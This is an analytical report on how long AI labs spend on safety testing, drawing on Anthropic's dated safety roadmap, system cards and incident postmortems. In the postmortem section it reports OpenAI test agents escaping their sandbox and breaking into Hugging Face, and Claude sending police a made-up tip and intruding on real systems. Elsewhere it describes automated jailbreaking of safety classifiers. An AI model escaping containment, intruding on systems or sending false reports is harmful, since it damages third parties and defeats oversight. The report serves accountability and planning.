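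UK AISI had less time to test Claude Opus 4.6 than Claude Opus 4.5. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days from 13 November 2025, including six working days if those are calendar days. Less than three months later, it had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the work may have gone faster the second time, because UK AISI compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could perhaps reuse tests it had already built. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and decided that it could not offer a formal assessment without much more work. CAISI had a week with each of the two Opus models.

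Since September 2024, the trend in testing time has depended on the tester. The Financial Times' sources were probably right that OpenAI's testers had much longer with GPT-4 than many had with later models. But METR had its short access to o1-preview seven months before the Financial Times report, and its longest documented access to an OpenAI model came four months after the report.

Missing entries could change this picture in either direction. A lab that allowed plenty of time has a reason to advertise it, but outside testers may mention length mainly to caution readers about their results. METR, for example, described its work on o3 as taking "only three weeks". If testers often do this, the published periods are shorter than usual.

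The table can't show whether testing time has shrunk recently, as testers told Axios, because its latest testing period of known length ended in April 2026. METR's list includes an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, but doesn't give its length. Comparing that evaluation with earlier ones would require METR to publish the dates on which it received each checkpoint, finished its tests and lost access. Its log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives most of this information in only eight entries.

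## Dated safety plans compared with what happened

System cards come out after most of the testing is over, so they rarely show how long a company had expected the work to take. A plan with dates can show this. In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) logs its changes to the list, and when it finishes or substantially alters a goal, it moves the old version to an archive, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), so readers can compare the first date for a goal with what happened.

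Most of the goals concern security, policy or new tools, and none is an evaluation of a particular model. They are still useful here because Anthropic set each date before it knew how the work would go.

The dates are not binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy that requires the roadmap, describes them as public goals and not "hard commitments". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic accepted that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that even what the policy presents as commitments are not really commitments.

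### The goals and their outcomes

The table lists every goal that Anthropic had finished, changed or retired by 19 October 2026. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Goal | First target | Revisions | Outcome | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start security research projects | 1 April | None | Done by 2 April | – |
| Prototype of a highly secure workplace, phase 1 | 15 May | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", 30 September | Another security goal took priority |
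| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September | Renamed | Achieved, 30 September | The old name implied too narrow a method |
| Report on data retention | 1 April | None | Report finished 29 March, goal marked completed 5 May | Other internal processes made a follow-up goal unnecessary |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July | None | Complete as of 8 July | The company's Advanced AI Framework met the goal |
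| Keep Claude's training and testing in line with its constitution | 1 October | Reworded 10 July | Retired 19 October | The company is reconsidering which alignment goals work best |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October | The new system outperformed outside participants |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added 19 October | Still open | The company is building more data centres |

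Anthropic also stated how confident it was about several goals. It was "highly confident" that it would start the security projects and finish the data-retention report, and it did both early or within about a day of the target. It had only moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal, which it finished well ahead of time, and in most of the constitution goal, which it retired. The company seems to have had some idea of which dates were uncertain, though with so few goals this could be luck.

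### Three days early or 34 days late

Anthropic has agreements with some customers not to store any of their data. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic planned to write an internal report on the problem by 1 April and, within six weeks of finishing it, either publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one.

Anthropic finished the report on 29 March, three days early. On 5 May it decided against a new goal, and the archive lists that day as the completion date, 34 days after the target. That date is correct for the end of the follow-up, but a planner who wants to know how long such a report takes could easily use it by mistake. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February, so the report took at most 38 days from then, compared with 75 days if counted to the archive's completion date. Both figures leave out any work the staff did before 19 February.

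The decision also removed a date that outsiders could have checked. Anthropic said that it had begun a major project on data retention and that other internal processes would keep it moving. They may well, but if the project runs late, nobody outside the company will be able to tell.

Two other goals have uncertain finishing dates, because the date of an announcement is only the latest date on which the work could have ended. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen its security projects "by April 2nd", a day after the target, but it may have chosen them in March and announced them later. It considered its policy framework to meet the July goal "as of" 8 July, a week after the target.

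### The security prototype

The clearest delay on the roadmap was in the secure-workplace project. Anthropic wanted to simulate, on a very small scale, how its staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. On 2 April it set a 15 May deadline for phase 1, an inventory of the components it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the deadline back 138 days to 30 September, which extended the time allowed from 43 days to 181.

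Anthropic said it made the change because it wanted to use the same resources for its broader security goal, where it expected a greater benefit, and because early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. If staff stopped work on phase 1 for four months, 43 days may have been a good estimate of how long the work would take. If they began and found it much harder than expected, the estimate was too low. A log of hours would distinguish between these explanations, but the roadmap contains only dates.

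Anthropic's explanation that its priorities changed warrants some caution. The company has promised to try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it can't carry it out, so a change of priorities is the easier reason to publish. The explanation may still be true, and the company's expansion of the broader security goal in October is consistent with it.

The size of the delay also depends on which plan it is measured against, as it does for software overruns. The first version of the roadmap, from February, set no separate deadline for phase 1 and gave each security project about six months to produce a working answer to its main questions. Six months from 2 April is 2 October, so a project that finished on 30 September was on time under the February plan but 138 days late under the April one.

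Because of a typing error, Anthropic's roadmap page (2026) briefly gave a third baseline. In June it listed the phase 1 deadline as 15 September, which the company corrected to 30 September on 29 July. Anyone who had copied the June date would later have counted the project as 15 days late.

Anthropic's work also differed somewhat from the plan, which makes it hard to judge how long the original task would have taken. In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal. It had listed the controls it would need, built prototype environments and run work in them to see how much they reduced productivity. The prototypes went beyond phase 1, which called only for an inventory and an analysis. But Anthropic had not concentrated on physical security, which the project description had included, and it reported no separate analysis of timelines, though it had studied the systems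 that would take longest to change.

The other prototype met its date, but its description also changed. It was meant to "sign" a model's outputs so that Anthropic could prove which model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) had produced them. Anthropic had called this "provable inference" and now calls it "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to get the assurance it wants. It also extended signing to all its internal traffic, which is more than a prototype needed. It may still be unclear whether the finished system meets the original "provable" standard.

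These choices greatly affect the overall result. The next table shows how many days late each of the six finished goals was, with negative numbers for goals that finished early. The generous reading uses revised deadlines and counts work announced soon after the deadline as finished on time. The strict reading uses the first deadline and the latest possible finishing date.

| Goal | Generous reading | Strict reading |
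|---|---|---|
| Starting the security projects | 0 | 1 |
| Secure-workplace prototype, phase 1 | 0 | 138 |
| Output-verification prototype | 0 | 0 |
| Data-retention report | −3 | 34 |
| Policy proposals | 0 | 7 |
| Automated red-teaming | −87 | −87 |
| Average | −15 | 15.5 |

Anthropic was therefore about two weeks early or about two weeks late on average, depending on how one reads the public log. The red-teaming goal alone has a large effect on either average. Without it, Anthropic would be 36 days late on average under the strict reading.

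### A goal retired after its deadline

The goal most relevant to safety evaluations is the one Anthropic neither completed nor described as missed. By 1 October, Anthropic aimed to have a systematic check of its training data against Claude's constitution (its public statement of how it wants its models to behave) and regular assessments of whether the models followed it. It also planned to red-team its own arguments that the models were aligned, probably by testing whether its methods could catch models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

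Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, having carried out much of the plan. The public constitution was up to date, and the alignment assessments in all recent system cards used evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The company had also tried the check on its training data, found that it caught nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later check of a sample also found nothing. Dropping the check was sensible once Anthropic had learned that it added little, but the company still finished less work than it had planned.

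The red-teaming is more troubling. Anthropic acknowledged that it had done this "not as extensively as we had intended", but didn't publish how much it had planned, how much it did, or why it did less. The team may have run out of time, or decided that further exercises would teach it little, so the evidence doesn't establish that testing was compressed.

In February the company warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release. The techniques still appeared in the recent system cards, and the shortfall was in the red-teaming instead. A planner who had added spare time only for interpretability would have added it to the wrong task.

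Anthropic had also reworded the goal in July. It originally planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days start when the company deploys a model trained on the changed constitution. Anthropic called this a clarification, and perhaps it had always meant that, but the new wording can make the deadline much later. Suppose it changed the text internally on 1 August and deployed the model on 1 October. The public version would be due by 30 October on a literal reading of the old wording, but by 30 December under the new one. Publishing in mid-December would therefore be on time instead of more than six weeks late.

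Someone counting completed and missed goals could easily leave out a retired one. Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss roadmap changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first, so it had no changes to discuss. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, before the goal's deadline. The next report would be a natural place to explain how much red-teaming the company had intended and why it did less.

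### Red-teaming in two days

Anthropic's biggest error in the other direction was on automated red-teaming. The company pays outsiders through a bug bounty programme to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. It wanted an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants combined at getting past its classifiers, the programs that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It called this a research problem whose progress "may be hard to predict", and gave itself until 1 January 2027.

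The work finished on 6 October 2026, 87 days early. It took 229 days from the day Anthropic set the goal, 28% less than the planned 316. This shows that people don't always underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when the research problem is difficult and the solution is uncertain.

Progress may have looked worse from outside a few months earlier. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reviewed the August edition and described "marginal progress" on a group of goals that included the red-teaming goal. That edition covered events up to 15 July, 83 days before Anthropic met the goal.

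Anthropic tested the new system against people taking part in bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. Both had to get past three generations of classifiers on the same eight questions, which made 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other, a strong result despite some limits. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical ones, and Anthropic judged the result itself. Counting only the best submission for each question also leaves out how many different weaknesses people found.

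The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. A three-week bounty lasts 504 hours, roughly 10 to 20 times as long. However, that is calendar time, and participants may have spent only a few evenings on the problem. The system's running time also excludes the months Anthropic spent building it. It is unclear whether all 24 comparisons took 24 to 48 hours in total or each took that long. If each did, running them all at once would take at most two days, but running them one after another would take 24 to 48 days.

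Even so, the result is a warning against copying old durations. Most of the recording errors described so far make past work look shorter than it was, but an accurate record can be much too long once the method changes. Suppose a lab's last red-teaming round took 46 days:

| Stage | Last round | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Finding jailbreaks | 30 days | 2 days |
| Reviewing them | 4 days | 4 days |
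| Changing the classifiers | 8 days | 8 days |
| Testing again | 4 days | 4 days |
| Total | 46 days | 18 days |

These made-up numbers illustrate two possible mistakes. A planner who copied the old total would allow more than twice the time needed. A planner who divided the old total by 15, because finding jailbreaks had become 15 times as fast, would allow about three days for 18 days of work. The next round could also take longer than the table shows, because an automated system may produce far more jailbreaks for people to review.

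Overestimating how long safety work takes can also lead to less testing. A lab that still believes red-teaming takes months may decide it has no time for it before a release, even though the search itself would take two days.

### From three months to six

Anthropic changed a testing schedule before it had a roadmap, and that time it said openly that the schedule had been too tight. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required an evaluation whenever a model's effective compute rose fourfold. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method.) It also required one every three months, to catch gains from further training and better tools.

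The rule was still in force in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), question-and-answer sets were quick to run, but realistic virtual environments, in which a model could act by itself, needed a great deal of engineering.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says the company used the extra days to improve the tests. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

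The main reason for the longer interval seems to have been quality. The lateness can't have been the main reason, because three days is only about 3% of three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that the longer interval was meant to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", where elicitation means trying to draw out everything a model can do. The 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains more fully, in its list of changes, that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

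This is plausible given the 2024 policy's target of about a month for testing and the resulting decision. If every round took that long, a team testing every three months would have two months between rounds to build new tests, and a team testing every six months would have five.

This is better evidence than anything on the roadmap that a schedule harmed testing, because the company that set the schedule admitted the harm. But it isn't evidence of faulty memory, because Anthropic knew exactly how many days late it was, although it also found that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous. A lab with accurate dates can still commit to more rounds of testing than its staff can do well.

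The post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the new interval "weaker than the original RSP". It also objected to a promise to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and preferred a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. In a discussion of the same criticism, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team replied that they didn't understand this objection. They conceded that the earlier tests had drawn out significantly less than the models could do, but thought the models were far enough from the danger thresholds for the risk to be low.

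The critics and the company can both be right, because each round gets more time but a model can also improve for twice as long before the next full assessment. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that, under the new policy, Anthropic no longer fixed its evaluations in advance and left employees to design them. This lets testers replace tests that are no longer useful, but it makes it harder to predict from one round how long the next will take.

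### Dates still to check

The goals that Anthropic has closed so far are skewed towards early finishes. Three goals had a target of 1 January 2027: automated red-teaming, automated investigation of attacks, and centralised records of AI development. By 19 October only red-teaming was finished. Any of the three that closed by then had to be early, and none could yet be recorded as late. The table of outcomes will probably look worse, or at least no better, once the target date for the other two has passed.

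Public targets may also include a safety margin. Anthropic wrote that it hoped to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule", and a company that expects to need six months may prefer to announce eight. Meeting the later date would show little about whether the six-month estimate was accurate. The roadmap doesn't contain such estimates, or what staff remembered about similar work, so it can't be used to test the memory-bias account directly. The results do count against the simpler idea that a lab underestimates all its safety work by about the same proportion.

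Some goals can be met on time even if the planned work isn't done, because they allow an alternative. Anthropic plans to publish either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, by 15 January 2027. The data-retention goal had a similar choice. A proposal on embedding independent evaluators in AI companies is due on 15 December 2026 and has no such alternative.

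One date outside the roadmap is also worth checking. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The six-week figure is an estimate until training begins. Checking it will require the original planned start date, the actual start date, and an account of the safety work Anthropic completed in between. The actual start should also be compared with the January date, because the delay may last longer than six weeks.

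A fair comparison of Anthropic with another lab, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would need similar records from that lab: dated safety goals with their original targets, every later revision, and a definition of finished work that the lab wrote before it began. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published and updated fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who makes decisions. A promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability can be valuable, but it gives no date to compare with the outcome.

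## Incident reports and postmortems

A postmortem is a written review of a failure or finished project that covers what happened, when and why. The postmortems AI labs publish after incidents contain some of the most exact dates these companies release, occasionally down to the hour. They are much more useful for dating a failure than for finding out how long the testing before it took.

### How a timeline takes shape

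After an incident, reviewers put together a timeline from alerts, log entries, software changes and chat messages. It usually shows when the problem began, when somebody noticed it, when responders limited the harm and when they fixed the problem.

Even with timestamps, someone has to decide which event counts as the start of a problem and which counts as its discovery. An engineer who saw an odd graph on Monday and raised the alarm on Wednesday has a reason to date the discovery to Wednesday. The company has a similar reason to choose a late start date, because a problem that went unnoticed for three days is less embarrassing than one that went unnoticed for three weeks.

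An explanation that names a single cause can also distort a timeline. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts and anger. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described several changes, including a new training signal from users' ratings and better use of memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have caused the problem. The second account is probably more accurate, and a timeline based on the first would have covered the ratings but omitted the other changes.

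### Knowing how it ended

Reviewers also know the outcome, which the people they are reviewing did not. This can cause hindsight bias, making the outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group the result, and told each of the other groups that a different outcome had happened. All the students then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

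Given the same facts, students rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the equivalent figures were 21% and 38%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

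People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Most people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened.

The effect has replicated well. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found a modest but consistent effect, averaging 0.39 standard deviations. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. Professionals reviewing real work have a related problem. In a 1991 study by Caplan and colleagues, anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

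None of these experiments measured how long anything took. Hindsight could still change a recorded duration, because a reviewer who knows about a disaster will search further back for warnings and may date the incident from the earliest one. That makes the incident look longer, whereas people protecting themselves tend to make it look shorter, so it's hard to guess whether a given timeline is too long or too short.

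### Reviews without blame

Many software companies try to reduce self-protection by holding blameless postmortems, a practice that John Allspaw popularised at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012. Reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what information they had and why their actions made sense to them. Nobody is punished for an honest account, so companies hope that an engineer who noticed an early warning sign, such as an odd graph, will admit when they saw it.

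The best evidence that people report more mistakes when they feel safe doing so comes from outside software. Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units in 1996 and found that those with more open and supportive leaders recorded more medication errors, probably because staff hid fewer of them. Nørbjerg (2003) found that reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 after Denmark protected them from punishment for reporting their mistakes. There is also good evidence that reviews in general are useful. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and estimated that well-run debriefings improve performance by 20% to 25%.

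These studies suggest that people disclose more when they feel safe and that reviewing past work is worthwhile. They don't test whether the dates in blameless postmortems are accurate, and an engineer who doesn't fear blame can still misremember when something happened.

### Four incidents and their intervals

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show which durations become public. The table uses the date each company treated as the start.

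| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to fix | Length of earlier testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 3 days | Hours for a first measure, about 2 days for the full rollback | Not given |
| Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025 | About 4 weeks for one fault, about 1 week for another | Less than a week | Not given |
| False police tip, July 2026 | 72 days | At most 11 days until Anthropic cut off internet access | Happened during a test |
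| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | 11 days | 1 day until initial containment | Happened during a test |

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The start and the rollback are easy to date from release records. The detection date is more a matter of judgement, since some expert testers had reported before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, and counting from their reports would put detection before the incident began.

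The Anthropic dates come from *Model output quality* (2025), a status log that the company updated for customers during its investigation. One fault lowered the quality of some answers from 5 August to 4 September, and another did so from 26 August to 5 September. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that it had begun investigating the previous week, but it did not give the day, so the detection times in the table are approximate. The first fault lasted 30 days, but more users would have noticed it only in the last six, after it became worse on 29 August. The log dates two faults, while Anthropic's postmortem of 17 September covered three.

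OpenAI's account and Anthropic's log both omit how long the labs tested beforehand, as might be expected. OpenAI listed its types of test: automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. On their length, it said only that internal experts "spend significant time" with each new model, which might mean hours or weeks. The omission from Anthropic's log is weaker evidence, because customers reading a status page mostly want to know whether the service works.

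OpenAI had a fair reason not to discuss how long testing took. By its own account, it had no test for sycophancy before release, so running the same tests for twice as long would probably have found nothing more. It said it overruled its uneasy experts because the other results looked good. With another week, the experts might have worked out what felt wrong, but nobody outside the company can judge that without knowing how long they had. OpenAI also said it might add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before release, but did not say how long that would last either.

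### When the Hugging Face breach began

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the start of "the relevant events" to 8 July and the detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. It also describes earlier episodes in May and June, so the time to detection could be quite different depending on which events are counted.

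| Counting from | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's first attempt to get past its network limits, 8 May | Detection, 19 July | 72 |
| The same attempt, 8 May | An internal team sees similar behaviour, around 26 May | About 18 |
| Agents take over an internal service, 26 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, 27 June | 1 |
| Start of "the relevant events", 8 July | Detection, 19 July | 11 |
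| First break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | Detection, 19 July | 8 |

OpenAI can defend 8 July as the start date because the models used a different weakness that month, and the company had taken the affected service offline after the earlier activity. However, it had trained some of the agents involved while that earlier activity was going on, so the episodes weren't wholly separate. The appropriate start date would be 11 July for measuring how long Hugging Face was exposed, and May for measuring how long OpenAI had been missing signs of trouble.

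Hindsight matters most for the alert on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. It would be fairer to judge the advice by how many of the similar alerts staff received that spring came to nothing, because knowing what happened in July makes the advice hard to excuse.

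The public learned these dates in stages, and early figures for how long an incident lasted are best treated as provisional. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, which means it had noticed at least three days before OpenAI did. OpenAI's (2026) first account, on 21 July, gave no starting date and did not mention the June alert. The company called those findings preliminary and may not yet have connected the alert to the break-in. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July and later corrected how long the campaign had lasted.

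That first account gave no length for any checks on the test environment before the evaluation started, but the dates in the technical report put an upper limit on one set of checks. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the internal service. It added restrictions that day and the next, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Any testing of the new restrictions before the restart must have taken no more than about two days. The agents were reaching the internet again on 8 July, but even two weeks of checks might have missed the weakness they used, because it was previously unknown.

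### A false tip and the 72 days before anyone noticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for witnesses. Neither Anthropic nor the police noticed. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

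Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police then searched their own records and found the submission, which was dated 18 July in both their records and Anthropic's. Nobody could remember the event, so an account based on memory would have included nothing from before the autumn.

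Together, the records show that Anthropic didn't know about the tip for 72 days, then knew for another nine before telling the police, a total delay of 81 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Better monitoring would shorten the first part of the delay, and a quicker decision to notify the police would shorten the second. Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by 9 October, when it published its findings.

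Anthropic explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had not named the affected organisations, partly at their request, and had given less detail about each case for the same reason. If a public report omits a date, the company may therefore have it on file but have withheld it for confidentiality.

Even good logs help only if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan missed a fourth, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing set of transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, after the incident had been in the company's records for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search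 to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found no further cases as serious as those four.

Sometimes an incident leaves no logs to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 when safeguards did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms and logging was also off. The company could date the gap, but without logs it would struggle to reconstruct what happened during it.

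### The evaluations nobody reviews

Companies usually write a postmortem because something visibly went wrong. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), an influential handbook on running large computer systems, lists common triggers such as downtime that users notice, lost data, a slow repair and a failure of monitoring. Anyone affected can also request a postmortem. But if an evaluation planned for ten days takes eighteen and the model is then released without trouble, none of the listed triggers applies. The delay will probably go unreviewed, though that round may be the most useful one for the next planner to know about.

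This can bias even an accurate collection of postmortems. Suppose a lab plans a ten-day round of testing for each of ten models. In six rounds, the testers find nothing unusual and finish on time. In the other four, they find a serious problem, and fixing and retesting extends each round to 18 days. Three of the models from the six shorter rounds later fail in public because the testers missed something.

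| Rounds | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| With a postmortem | 3 | 10 days |
| Without a postmortem | 7 | 14.6 days |
| All | 10 | 13.2 days |

In this invented example, a planner who relied on the three postmortems would allow ten days for work that takes 13 on average, even though every date in them is correct. Postmortems could also overstate the time needed, if long, troubled evaluations more often ended in public failures. Readers can't tell from published postmortems which bias is more common, because these leave out the other rounds of testing and usually don't include how long testing took.

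A lab could avoid much of this by choosing some rounds for review before it knows their outcomes, for instance every fifth one, and also reviewing any round that overran its plan by more than a quarter. The review could be as short as a page, listing the planned and actual dates, the failed runs and the tests the team dropped. Hindsight would also distort reviews less when the round had ended without incident.

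## Whether low estimates cause short testing

Better records will lengthen testing only if labs use them to set their schedules. If a lab sets the launch date first, its estimate of how long the last round took will have little effect on testing time. A low estimate and a fixed launch date can also both affect testing for the same release.

### A schedule that loses twelve days

Suppose a round of testing needs 27 working days, but the manager remembers a similar round taking 20, about the same proportional error that students made when they had just folded paper rabbits. The lab sets a release date and plans to give testers the model 20 working days before it. The model arrives five working days late, but the release date stays the same, so the testers have 15 days.

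| | Model on time | Model 5 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Manager remembers 27 days | 27 days, none missing | 22 days, 5 missing |
| Manager remembers 20 days | 20 days, 7 missing | 15 days, 12 missing |

The testers lose seven days to the estimate and five to the late model. If the work needs N days, the planner allows E, and the model is L days late, then:

shortfall = (N − E) + L = (27 − 20) + 5 = 12

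Shortening a schedule can cut a larger share of the tests than of the time. If setup and reporting take six days regardless of how many tests the team runs, the full 27-day schedule has 21 days for tests and the short 15-day one has nine. The team loses 44% of its time but has to drop more than half its tests.

Blaming the estimate for seven of those days assumes that the lab would have allowed 27 if the manager had remembered correctly. But perhaps the lab had promised to launch at a conference and couldn't finish training any sooner. In that case it has a window of W = 20 days, whatever anyone remembers:

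shortfall = (N − W) + L

The estimate no longer appears in the formula. With an accurate memory of how long earlier work took, the team could have foreseen the shortfall and asked for more staff or chosen more carefully which tests to drop. But the lab would still have been seven days short, even before the model was late.

Asking testers whether they got the time they requested won't reliably reveal the problem. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review of research on rushed software projects, describes one measure of pressure as the share of the estimated time that a customer negotiates away:

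pressure = (estimated time − negotiated time) / estimated time

If the work needs 27 days and the manager gets 20, the pressure is 26% when the manager correctly estimated 27 days, but zero when the manager estimated 20. The measure would therefore fail to show a shortage caused by faulty memory.

### Estimates that follow the deadline

A short schedule can also cause a low estimate. The review describes a study by Jemielniak in which some software engineers admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what their managers and the customer wanted to hear. A tester who knows that the launch is three weeks away may well say that three weeks will be enough. Similarly, the students with the computer tutorial predicted later finishing dates when they had a later deadline. So a low estimate in a planning document is weak evidence of a memory error unless the planner wrote it before learning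 the launch date.

Deadline problems and underestimates often occur together. In Verner and colleagues' study of failed software projects, also in the review, the delivery date had affected development in 93% of projects and managers had underestimated the work in 81%, so at least 74% had both problems. These percentages can't show how much either problem contributed to the failures, since delivery dates may have affected development in successful projects nearly as often.

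The review contains some support for keeping better records. Smite and Gencel found that many estimates went wrong for lack of historical data, even in organisations with the highest rating for well-managed processes. However, someone with no data may be guessing, which is a different problem from remembering a past project as shorter than it was.

### Rival causes

It is hard to tell from outside a lab why an access window was short, but the possible causes would leave different evidence in the lab's records.

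| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Low estimates | The schedule matches what planners remember, and correcting their figure lengthens the next one |
| Competition or a fixed launch date | The date comes first, and a longer estimate doesn't change it |
| Late checkpoints | The plan allowed enough time, but the model arrived late and the release date stayed the same |
| Dependence on voluntary access | Outside testers get less time than the lab's own staff, and have little power to ask for more |
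| Limited computing access | Testers spend days waiting for runs, and would finish on time with a larger allowance |
| Faster automated tests | The window shrinks, but testers complete as many useful tests as before |
| Testing moved to earlier stages | The final window shrinks, but the total time spent on all versions does not |

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2024 is a fairly clear case of testing to a fixed launch date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people told the Washington Post that the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the tests took one week. The Sun Journal, which carried the story, quotes one person as saying that the company planned its launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

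These accounts come from a single newspaper investigation, but OpenAI partly confirmed them. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a representative of the company's preparedness team called the timing "squeezed" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The week presumably covered only the catastrophic-risk tests, since red-teamers had had access to GPT-4o since early March. Faulty memory is unlikely to explain the short schedule, because the procedure was new and planners had little or no earlier experience of it to misremember. The launch date also explains the hurry well enough.

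Competition may explain why companies set such dates. People who described the testing of o3 in 2025 said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues more generally that labs design their internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, and that competition shortens the time for finding failures. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it does not measure how many days of testing competition removes.

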